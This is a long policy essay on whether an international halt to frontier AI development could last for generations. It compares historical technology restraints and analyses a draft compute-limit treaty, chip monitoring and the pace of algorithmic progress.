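*On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks there is a 50% chance of disaster if companies develop AI as fast as they can. Suppose that the risk starts there, that safety research halves it at regular intervals, and that governments will resume development when it falls to 1%. The risk must then fall by a factor of 50, which takes about 5.64 halvings (2^5.64 ≈ 50). The last column shows the chance that a halt would survive long enough if it had a 1% chance of collapsing each year.

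| Time to halve the risk | Time to get from 50% to 1% | Chance that the halt lasts that long |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 11 years | 89% |
| 10 years | 56 years | 57% |
| 50 years | 282 years | 6% |

The halving times are invented, and nobody has measured the real one. Still, they show how people who agree on the danger and the acceptable risk can disagree about whether a pause should last a decade or nearly three centuries. Lowering the acceptable risk to 0.1% would add another 3.3 halvings, or 166 years at the slowest rate.

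Real progress would be less regular. Carlsmith expects the first few years to be the most valuable, because researchers would deal with the easier problems first, so later halvings would probably take longer. Enhancement might bring almost no improvement for 35 years and then a great deal. But in Bostrom's model, which counts only the interests of people already alive, very slow progress usually favours launching sooner, because they would gain so little from waiting.

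The people who started the pause wouldn't know how fast the work would go. After twenty disappointing years, they might be five years from a solution or two hundred, and they would have to decide whether to continue without knowing which.

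## Has any technology been held back for generations?

Governments, churches and scientists have all held back technologies that somebody wanted, in a few cases for more than a century. How much we can learn about AI from these cases depends on what exactly they gave up, who made them do it, how useful the technology would have been to them, how long the restraint lasted, and why it ended.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held off because of harms that wouldn't have directly affected them. Several of the most famous examples of restraint don't meet this demanding standard.

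### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The best-known example comes from *Giving Up the Gun*, a short 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Portuguese sailors brought the first guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war. Japanese smiths soon copied them, and by 1575 a single army could put 10,000 gunners into battle. Perrin claimed that the Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who took power at the start of the seventeenth century, then made gun-making a state monopoly and let it wither, largely because the samurai resented facing quickly trained peasants with guns. In his account, swords, spears and bows prevailed until an American fleet under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853.

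Perrin took this as proof that people can control technology. Reviewing the book in *A Giant Step Back*, Watt (1979) doubted that an episode in a closed feudal country during a long peace could prove so much.

Historians of Japan have a more basic objection, that the Japanese never gave up their guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) brings together Japanese research that English-language writers have mostly ignored. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to protect their crops from animals, and they often had more than the samurai. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and the samurai 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. After the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back in 1639.

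Shooting at people became rare. According to Enomoto, the shogunate punished private violence harshly, and lords and villagers reached an informal understanding that neither would use guns against the other. Villagers who took guns to a protest fired them as signals. Villages also decided who could be trusted with a gun and had to report gun repairs to their lord.

Perrin was closer to the truth about manufacturing. The newsletter writer lupusyonderboy describes in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* how the shogunate ordered gunsmiths in 1607 to move to one town and clear every order with the government. The government paid them even when it wanted no guns. For most of the eighteenth century, its standing order alternated yearly between 35 large guns and 250 small ones. At that rate, replacing the 10,000 guns of 1575 would have taken about 70 years.

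Historians disagree about why production fell. The newsletter quotes Peter Lorge, who says the gunpowder revolution was "not so much halted or reversed as rendered irrelevant by peace," and Alexander Astroth, who thinks the shogunate deliberately stopped manufacturing and innovation, which kept rival lords from getting guns. At least one lord got around the controls. According to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, from MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftspeople to learn gun-making and then set up a hidden gun works.

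Tokugawa Japan is therefore a poor example of a ban but quite a good example of a freeze, because people kept the kind of gun they had and hardly improved it. The matchlock remained Japan's dominant firearm for more than three centuries, according to MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, while Western countries moved on to newer designs. This did the shoguns little harm as long as nobody attacked them. By the mid-nineteenth century they knew how far behind they were, but the government was broke, and it ended up urging the lords it had once disarmed to make their own guns. The shoguns had also been protecting their own power, so the case doesn't meet AI Impacts' definition.

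### Ming China at sea

In 1371 the first emperor of the Ming dynasty outlawed private sea trade and forbade his subjects to go to sea for any reason. He wanted to stop raiders who were stealing grain and kidnapping people along the coast. Zurndorfer (2023), in *Human Trafficking and Piracy in Early Modern East Asia*, finds that his orders ended the trafficking on the northern coast, but that over the longer term his policies failed to stop it and even encouraged it. Traders risked execution, but many coastal families lived by smuggling and local officials joined in. In the 1540s the court appointed an official who made progress against the smugglers, then removed him. In 1567, after 196 years, the court legalised private trade through one port, and piracy dropped to negligible levels.

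Between 1405 and 1433, the admiral Zheng He led huge Chinese fleets as far as East Africa. The Ming court then stopped funding the voyages and turned its attention to the Mongol threat in the north. Private traders kept sailing, but on shorter routes, and Chinese long-distance shipbuilding stagnated.

The Ming prohibition failed to stop smuggling, which any coastal family could do, but the halt to the treasure fleet lasted, since only the state could afford to send one out. Training a frontier model is more like sending out the treasure fleet, at least for now. If training becomes cheap enough for small groups, a government trying to stop it will have the same trouble as the Ming officials who tried to stop smuggling.

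### The Amish

The Amish, a Christian group with about 400,000 members in North America, are the best example of people giving up things they would find useful. Early in the twentieth century, their churches rejected car ownership, telephones in the home and electricity from the public grid, and most still do. Each local church decides whether a technology would weaken the family or the community, and it often compromises. Members may ride in a neighbour's car or use a telephone in a shed, and many workshops run power tools on compressed air.

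These rules have lasted for more than a century because each generation teaches them to the next, and because adults choose whether to be baptised into the church. Those who don't want to live by them can leave. The churches also revise the rules, and many now allow solar panels.

The Amish restrict what their own members use, but they don't try to stop anyone from inventing things. The surrounding society provides their hospitals and their defence, so they can refuse a technology without worrying about a hostile power that has it. A country that gave up AI on its own would have no such protection, and a worldwide ban would leave dissenters with nowhere to go. The Amish do show that people can judge technologies one at a time and accept real inconvenience for generations.

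### Weapons

Biological weapons are the obvious modern precedent, since a treaty bans the whole class. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969. It already had nuclear weapons and saw little military need for germs, which are slow and hard to aim. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, but it did not provide for inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. The convention now has nearly 190 members but still has no inspectorate, and the American government says that Russia and North Korea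 have offensive programmes. No government openly defends having biological weapons, which suggests that the norm against them is stronger than the enforcement.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions the convention but concedes that a halt to AI has no perfect historical analogy. AI might need more monitoring than other technologies because the same computers do both dangerous and harmless work. Biological weapons pose a similar problem, since a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can look alike.

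In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what researchers have learned from the period, describes it as a brief time when great powers seriously discussed avoiding a nuclear arms race. The review also reports a warning from the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals can't be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. An AI freeze that began while American companies were ahead would invite the same complaint from China.

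The United States also tried secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, a rule known as "born secret". Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for restricting AI research. The rule is still in force after 80 years, but it did not stop the Soviet Union, helped by spies, from testing its first bomb three years after the law passed.

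The effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons has gone better. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but today nine do. Countries have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Many countries that went without had a substitute, because they could rely on the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Others gave in to pressure, and some governments have used force, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

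This is impressive, but it falls short of what most supporters of a pause want. The countries that already had nuclear weapons kept and improved them for decades, and four more countries have acquired them since the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The world has survived nine nuclear powers so far, but it might not survive a single failure of an AI pause if superintelligence is as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

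### Biology

The closest thing to a true pause began in July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared creating dangerous microbes by accident. Scientists around the world complied, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The American government issued its first guidelines in 1976, and revised versions still apply to research it funds.

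This restraint lasted about seven months. Unlike most of the other cases, it had a stated purpose, and it ended when the scientists thought they had achieved it. The researchers belonged to a small community, depended largely on public money, and had no products on the market yet. They could also start with the safest experiments and relax the rules when nothing went wrong. Carlsmith's advice to approve AI development one step at a time is similar, but the companies and countries developing AI are already competing.

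Human reproductive cloning has stayed off-limits for much longer. In 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then outlawed cloning people, although the United States never passed a federal ban. Chinese researchers have since cloned monkeys, so human cloning is probably biologically possible, but nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Most people find the idea repugnant, and very few would gain anything from it. Cloning animals often fails or produces unhealthy offspring, and infertile couples have better options.

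The taboo on making gene-edited babies has failed once. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born in 2019. Scientists around the world condemned the work, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China made such experiments an explicit crime. Nobody is known to have repeated the experiments since.

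Parents who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can usually screen their embryos, so they give up little by not editing them. That could change if editing became safe and could improve on screening. In 2025 several scientific societies called for a ten-year moratorium on embryo editing, while new American companies raised money to research it.

The restraint could recover after He's breach because the direct harm fell on three children. A similar breach of an AI ban might do far more damage. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts' summary of its case studies, argues that the danger from nuclear waste grows roughly in proportion to the number of power plants, while a single powerful AI might endanger everyone. If so, rules that worked as well as those for nuclear power would not be good enough.

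### Supersonic flight and nuclear power

The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the sonic boom, and many other countries had similar rules. Concorde could fly at full speed over the Atlantic but not from New York to Los Angeles. The ban was easy to enforce because everyone under the flight path would hear a violation. Slower aircraft were a good substitute and used far less fuel. The ban exempted military aircraft, and a rule for AI might exempt military uses if the armed forces successfully pushed for it.

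In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the ban on civilian supersonic flight over land and set noise limits instead. Aircraft designers say they can now prevent the boom from reaching the ground or make it much quieter. It took 52 years, but this is close to how a pause should end, with engineers addressing the problem that justified the rule. AI safety is harder to test than a quieter boom, which people can judge by listening.

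Nuclear power is probably the most useful case for thinking about AI, because countries gave up something that clearly worked. The Atomic Energy Commission predicted in 1973 that nuclear plants would supply more than half of America's electricity by 2000, but they supplied about a fifth. According to AI Impacts, safety regulation made plants in the United States about ten times as expensive to build. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, a year after the Chernobyl accident, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.

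AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that some countries gave up $1 billion to $10 billion in value each year, and 1,000 to 10,000 lives, which were lost to air pollution from burning coal. The estimate is rough, since the group's summary mentions tens of billions of dollars a year for some countries.

The restraint on nuclear power partly sustained itself. Builders usually cut costs as they gain experience, but when countries stopped building reactors, the learning slowed and nuclear power became less competitive. A freeze on frontier AI might sustain itself in a similar way if researchers moved to other fields. AI Impacts is unsure about this, because developers might make progress towards dangerous systems without releasing many of them.

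Regulators had little reason to relent, since the public would blame them for an accident but give them little credit for cheaper electricity. AI Impacts found the same incentive among the ethics boards that review human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It estimates that such trials might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives, but the first Covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

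Some countries are now reconsidering nuclear power. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and two new reactors in the American state of Georgia came into service in 2023 and 2024. Microsoft wants power for its data centres and has agreed to buy the electricity from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner is preparing to restart. Demand for AI is therefore helping to end one of the longest restraints on a modern technology.

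### The cases side by side

| What people held back | Who did it | How long | How useful it was to them | What ended it, or where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making and improving guns | Tokugawa shogunate | About 250 years | Low while peace lasted | Foreign warships arrived in 1853 |
| Private sea trade | Ming court | 196 years, with much smuggling | High for coastal families | The court legalised it in 1567 |
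| Cars, grid power, home telephones | Amish churches | More than a century | High | Continues, with compromises |
| Biological weapons | Members of the 1972 convention | 51 years in force | Low for nuclear powers | Continues; the Soviet Union cheated |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Nuclear powers and treaty members | 56 years in force | High for threatened countries | Continues; nine countries have them |
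| Cloned babies | Governments and scientists | 29 years since Dolly | Very low | Continues; no confirmed breach |
| Gene-edited babies | Governments and scientists | Since the 1990s in parts of Europe | Low so far | Continues; a known breach in 2018 |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | Molecular biologists | About 7 months | High for researchers | Scientists agreed on precautions |
| Civil supersonic flight over land | United States and others | 52 years | Moderate | Trump ordered repeal in 2025 |
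| Nuclear power | Italy, Germany and others | Decades | Fairly high | Some countries are returning to it |

The two oldest cases concern a single country. The attempts to restrain a technology across most of the world began in the second half of the twentieth century, so none has lasted a hundred years.

### Which of these conditions does AI meet?

Most of the restraints that lasted required the people in charge to give up very little. The shoguns were at peace, nuclear powers didn't need anthrax, and hardly anyone wanted to be cloned. AI is different because companies can earn money from it at almost every stage. One reader made this objection to *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay arguing that regulation could stop AI while the rest of society carried on much as before. The reader argued that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break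 even a few years later, so politicians will find it harder to restrict AI than nuclear power.

AI Impacts raises a similar doubt about its own cases. The largest figures in its collection are for geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Geoengineering might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century and cost only $1 billion to $10 billion a year. But no single company or country would collect most of that benefit, so it is unclear how tempted anyone was to pursue it. AI Impacts expected AI's value to be easier to capture, and companies now sell access to their models worldwide.

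AI's military value is an even bigger obstacle. In none of the table's cases did rival great powers give up a weapon they all expected to be decisive. The great powers limited the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries but kept their own. A government might still give up superintelligence if its leaders believed the system would escape their control and destroy them. Much would depend on whether leaders believed this, and on whether they thought their rivals did.

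Isolation helped Japan, but a worldwide ban might not need it. As lupusyonderboy points out, Tokugawa Japan was almost a closed system, so disarming its warring lords was a little like disarming the world's warring powers. If a halt covered every country, there would be no outside power to force it open, as Commodore Perry did to Japan. But no government has the power over the United States and China that the shogun had over the other lords. He had already defeated them, held members of their families hostage and limited their fortifications, and he still couldn't keep Sendai from making guns.

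Frontier AI is harder to detect than a sonic boom but easier to detect than a secret germ laboratory. Peter Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and that large data centres hold most of them. (He works at MIRI and is not the Matthew Barnett who wrote about an indefinite pause.) Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and fit on a cheap portable drive, so nobody could easily prove to a rival that every copy was gone. A country that deleted a model would have much less to show inspectors than South Africa had after dismantling its nuclear bombs.

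Moral disgust at AI seems weak so far. Many people fear or dislike AI but still use it for homework and computer code, whereas almost nobody has a practical use for human cloning. Hoel wanted people to find AI research abhorrent, which was probably easier to imagine in 2021. Peter Barnett lists society's growing dependence on AI among the things that could leave governments unable to restrain it. Taboos can also weaken quickly. AI Impacts reports that the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on studying geoengineering, and the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years.

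The most encouraging feature is that people would have substitutes. Under a freeze, they would keep today's models, and Scher and colleagues would permit and encourage AI research for particular applications as long as it didn't advance general abilities. A hospital could keep improving software that reads scans, for example. For many users, this would be like flying at ordinary speed instead of supersonically. These substitutes would be less satisfying to a company that wants to automate its whole research staff, or to an army that thinks its enemy is trying to do the same.

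### The technologies nobody built

Any list of famous cases is a biased sample. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has been compiling cases in which people delayed, avoided or abandoned a technology, and his list at one point had about 160 candidates. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, because they remember arms races better than weapons that were never built. The physicist Edward Teller, for example, planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned weapons that would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed.

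Some governments may also have considered a technology in secret and dropped it without leaving any record. When historians do find an abandoned project, they may assume it would never have worked, because nobody showed that it could.

However, there is a bias in the other direction, because a researcher looking for restraint can easily mistake a bad product for a forbidden one. Maas suggests that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. Maas's list also includes a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, which is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of guns on Shiiba mountain. Maas describes the survey as preliminary and says many cases need further study.

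Maas gives the unusual example of the mechanised sawmill, which the English neglected for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed it. This belief was apparently more effective than many real laws have been. It probably worked because a sawmill was a risky investment and sawyers could still do the work by hand.

Maas doesn't think these cases make restraint on AI likely. Governments and companies have tended to drop technologies that needed many years of work before they produced results and had no profitable uses along the way, or technologies that a single institution controlled. AI has several competing developers and plenty of profitable uses. Maas concludes only that restraint has happened more often than a theory of pure self-interest would predict, so people shouldn't dismiss it as impossible.

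No one can calculate a success rate from these cases, because nobody knows how many technologies people seriously considered and gave up. The rate would also depend on whether one counts the Biological Weapons Convention as a success because most countries obeyed it or a failure because the Soviet Union didn't.

Even a perfect record would be weak evidence that a halt could last for centuries. Suppose the restraint on human cloning has had the same small chance of a breach every year since 1997. Twenty-nine years without one would still be compatible with a yearly chance of almost 10%, because at that rate about one in 20 such periods would pass without a breach (0.902^29 ≈ 0.05). For a halt to have an even chance of lasting three centuries, the yearly chance of a breach would have to be about 0.23%. Ruling out a higher chance with the same confidence would take about 1,300 years of observing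 a single unbroken restraint.

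## Could a ban be enforced as computing and algorithms improve?

We can't tell from past restraints whether a ban on AI could last for centuries, so the answer depends largely on enforcement. Most plans start with chips, which provide the computing power for AI, because inspectors can count them. AI progress also depends on data and algorithms, which are harder to control because anyone can copy them to a drive or, in the case of algorithms, carry them abroad in their head.

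Chips also come from very few places. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that AI chips need. China is building its own supply chain, but Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that nobody could run a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. Ten thousand H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity, draw about 10 megawatts around the clock.

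### The draft treaty, step by step

Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty to enforce a ban. The United States and China would lead it, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

Its first limit is on training. Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs are unrestricted. Existing models may receive up to 10^23 operations of further training. The technical body can make exceptions for work such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

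The limit was low even in 2025, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they limit the number of operations instead and leave a margin for better algorithms. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the thresholds should not affect most household and personal computing.

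Within 120 days, governments must also find every cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and move it to a declared facility if it is not already in one. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold because 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could carry out 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years for 10^24. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. Each government files a register of its clusters, updates it every 90 days, and gives 14 days' notice before anyone moves a chip. Broken chips stay on the register until inspectors certify their destruction.

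Inspectors also follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility. A factory whose output they can't track has to stop making AI chips.

At the declared facilities, inspectors check what the chips are doing. They can use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. They can also require slow connections between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so a data centre with slow connections could run models for customers but not train a large one. If the inspectors still can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator must switch the chips off.

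The treaty also restricts research, because developers could use better algorithms to get around a limit on computing. The restrictions cover research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, allow training to be spread over many small sites, or improve AI chips and their manufacture. Governments would interview people who used to do such research, keep track of where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development.

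If a member suspects cheating, it can request a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours after the draft treaty's Executive Council approves the request. But approval requires consensus, so the United States and China, the council's first two members, could each veto an inspection of their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't let members refuse a challenge inspection, although no member has ever requested one. The draft relies on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to make up for some of this weakness, and it forbids members to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote surveillance.

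Members would normally respond to a violation with sanctions first. If those fail, members may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members agree not to treat this as aggression. A country can withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or destroy its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The treaty can't guarantee that a nuclear power would tolerate any of this.

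### What inspectors could do now

A short pause within one country would need a much simpler enforcement system. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that the American government could order one with almost no preparation. It could, for example, make companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A looser rule might reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety work. Companies would then have to publish nearly all the code and results of their safety work so that outsiders could spot cheating. Auditors would check a few well-known companies.

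Checking a rival country is harder. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development. IFP, an American think tank, says more than 1,300 employees of AI companies backed the request, and it recommends using the government's AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* expresses caution about treating that dialogue as an arms-control negotiation.

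Some supporters think the United States and China could start at once. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, which AI Frontiers published in August, proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies, where they could read internal messages, code and computing records, and question employees. Inspectors with that access would probably notice a large forbidden training run. They would also learn the company's secrets, which is the difficulty Carlsmith raised about international regulators.

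Instruments could reveal less confidential information than human inspectors do, but they are less mature. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives a sceptical assessment, and its author knows of no prototype that meets the necessary standard. Researchers are working on some of the components. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record traffic into and out of a cluster even if neither side trusts the other's processors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes a method for checking a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough reply proves that the chip is near the server.

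Both methods need chips that somebody has declared or at least knows about. The fingerprinting paper explicitly leaves undeclared chips out of its scope.

### Finding the chips nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs for inspectors: stopping declared chips from doing forbidden work, keeping new chips from disappearing, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the third job to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model shrinks.

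Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the chips, but it was looking for large sites and using public sources, so an intelligence agency could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for after allowing for those that further work could trace.

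The table shows how they describe sites of different sizes. The last column uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions about how fast the chips would run.

| Capacity in H100s | Power | What an observer could see | Time to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | About 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | About 12 days |
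| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | About 28 hours |

The computers in an ordinary-looking container could therefore complete a forbidden training run in four months. This wouldn't be a catastrophe today, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they considered dangerous. But the treaty's limit is already much lower than the lowest limit satellites can enforce.

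The evidence on detecting data centres by satellite is also thin. It comes mainly from one image classifier, which found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Nobody was trying to hide those sites. Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out that a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would go undetected if a government made some effort to hide it.

Supporters of the treaty don't think it needs perfect coverage. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter projects in countries that refused to join. This is plausible while a dangerous project needs tens of thousands of chips, but becomes less so as that number falls.

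### What time does to a threshold

Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in training methods, lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year. If a dangerous training run took 100,000 chips today and progress continued at that rate, it would take 16 chips in eight years and one chip in ten and a half years.

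Other estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds yearly gains of about four- to fivefold, but its ranges run from no gain to tenfold. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* suggests gains of several-fold a year, perhaps tenfold or more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold. One of the three, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is based on the fall in the price of using openly released models, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. Because it concerns the cost of running models rather than training them, its agreement with the other two may be partly a coincidence.

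MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure. It estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 60-fold a year using a weighted average, or 16-fold using the median. One commenter thought the estimate too high but also considered threefold too low. Matching a capability is easier than reaching it first, partly because a developer can train a small model on a stronger model's answers. This would help a developer violating the ban match the best existing models, but probably not go far beyond them.

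### Would progress slow down under a ban?

These rates come from an industry that can run enormous experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations at small scales and found a total gain of about eightfold, whereas an earlier estimate had put a decade of progress at 22,000-fold. Much of the difference seems to come from innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. After accounting for these, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold for large runs. For a very small run of 10^16 operations, a decade of better algorithms might have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware.

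A ban would be easier to enforce if the largest gains from new algorithms appear only in large runs. Someone with a few hidden chips would then benefit much less from new algorithms than today's companies do, and would also have trouble discovering them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 operations and improves it a thousandfold at 10^25. A researcher limited to small runs might see only the doubling and abandon the method.

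*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper by the treaty's first author, gives evidence on the other side. It cites Peter Barnett's analysis of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, which found that about half needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. The treaty lets people keep 16 such chips without monitoring, so those experiments would have fitted within that limit. Scher also reports that industry researchers often see ideas succeed in small experiments and then fail in large ones, and concludes that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute holds back research.

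A ban would surely slow progress, but nobody knows by how much. Scher guesses informally that making the research illegal would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level.

### Three centuries of small improvements

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 operations today. Nobody knows the true figure, but two of the rival proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set their ban at that level. The MIRI treaty's limit of 10^24 would then start with a 1,000-fold safety margin. If methods become 1% more efficient each year, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 20 over 300 years (1.01^300 ≈ 19.8). At 10% a year, it falls by a factor of about 2.6 trillion (1.1^300 ≈ 2.6 × 10^12).

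| Efficiency gain per year | Total fall in compute needed over 300 years | Time until the 1,000-fold margin is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20-fold | 694 years |
| 3% | 7,100-fold | 234 years |
| 10% | 2.6 trillion-fold | 72 years |
| Threefold, as in recent estimates | Too large to be meaningful | 6 years |

For the margin to last 300 years, efficiency can't improve by more than about 2.3% a year. At that rate, the compute needed would take roughly 50 times as long to halve as it has recently. If progress fell in proportion to Scher's guess about effort, a threefold yearly gain would become one of between 1.1% and 11.6%. The margin would last more than six centuries at the low end and 63 years at the high end.

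The figure of 2.6 trillion is hard to take literally, because it would reduce 10^27 operations to an amount one H100 could do in under half a second. Learning anything takes some computation, so there must be a minimum, but nobody knows what it is. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than today's models do, which suggests that much better algorithms are possible.

Real progress would also be less steady. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone reduced the compute needed about sevenfold. Under a ban, one such invention could suddenly use up nearly a third of the 1,000-fold margin (on a log scale, since 7.2^3.5 ≈ 1,000), and the inventor might not tell anyone.

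The treaty allows for some of this. Its technical body would test the models that people train legally, and it could lower the thresholds immediately if it saw a danger. The lower thresholds would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep them. But lowering the limit on training would also require lowering the limit on unmonitored chips, and inspectors are already likely to struggle to find clusters of 16 chips.

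### What else would governments have to control?

A long ban therefore needs more than a limit on training compute, starting with controls on chip-making. If hardware kept improving 32-fold a decade, it would use up a 1,000-fold margin in about 20 years even if algorithms didn't improve. Scher and colleagues would let factories keep making AI chips but stop research into better ones. They say monitoring the factories would do little harm to other industries because AI chips are easy to tell apart from, say, smartphone chips. That seems right about monitoring, but the same advance in manufacturing can improve both kinds of chip, so a real halt to progress in AI chips would probably hold back phones and scientific computers too.

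A stricter option is for governments to dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a country that then broke the treaty might need a decade or more to build replacements, which would give others time to stop it. They rejected this option because it would take away the AI services people already use. A short ban can probably work without it, but the choice between dismantling the chips and keeping those services gets harder the longer the ban has to last.

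The second addition is control of research, which treaties have rarely attempted. Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to find secret projects. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For laboratories that operate openly, Scher favours automated checks of their code. Other mechanisms would change scientific life much more. They include monitoring software on researchers' work computers, secure offices where personal devices are forbidden, and official review before publication. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

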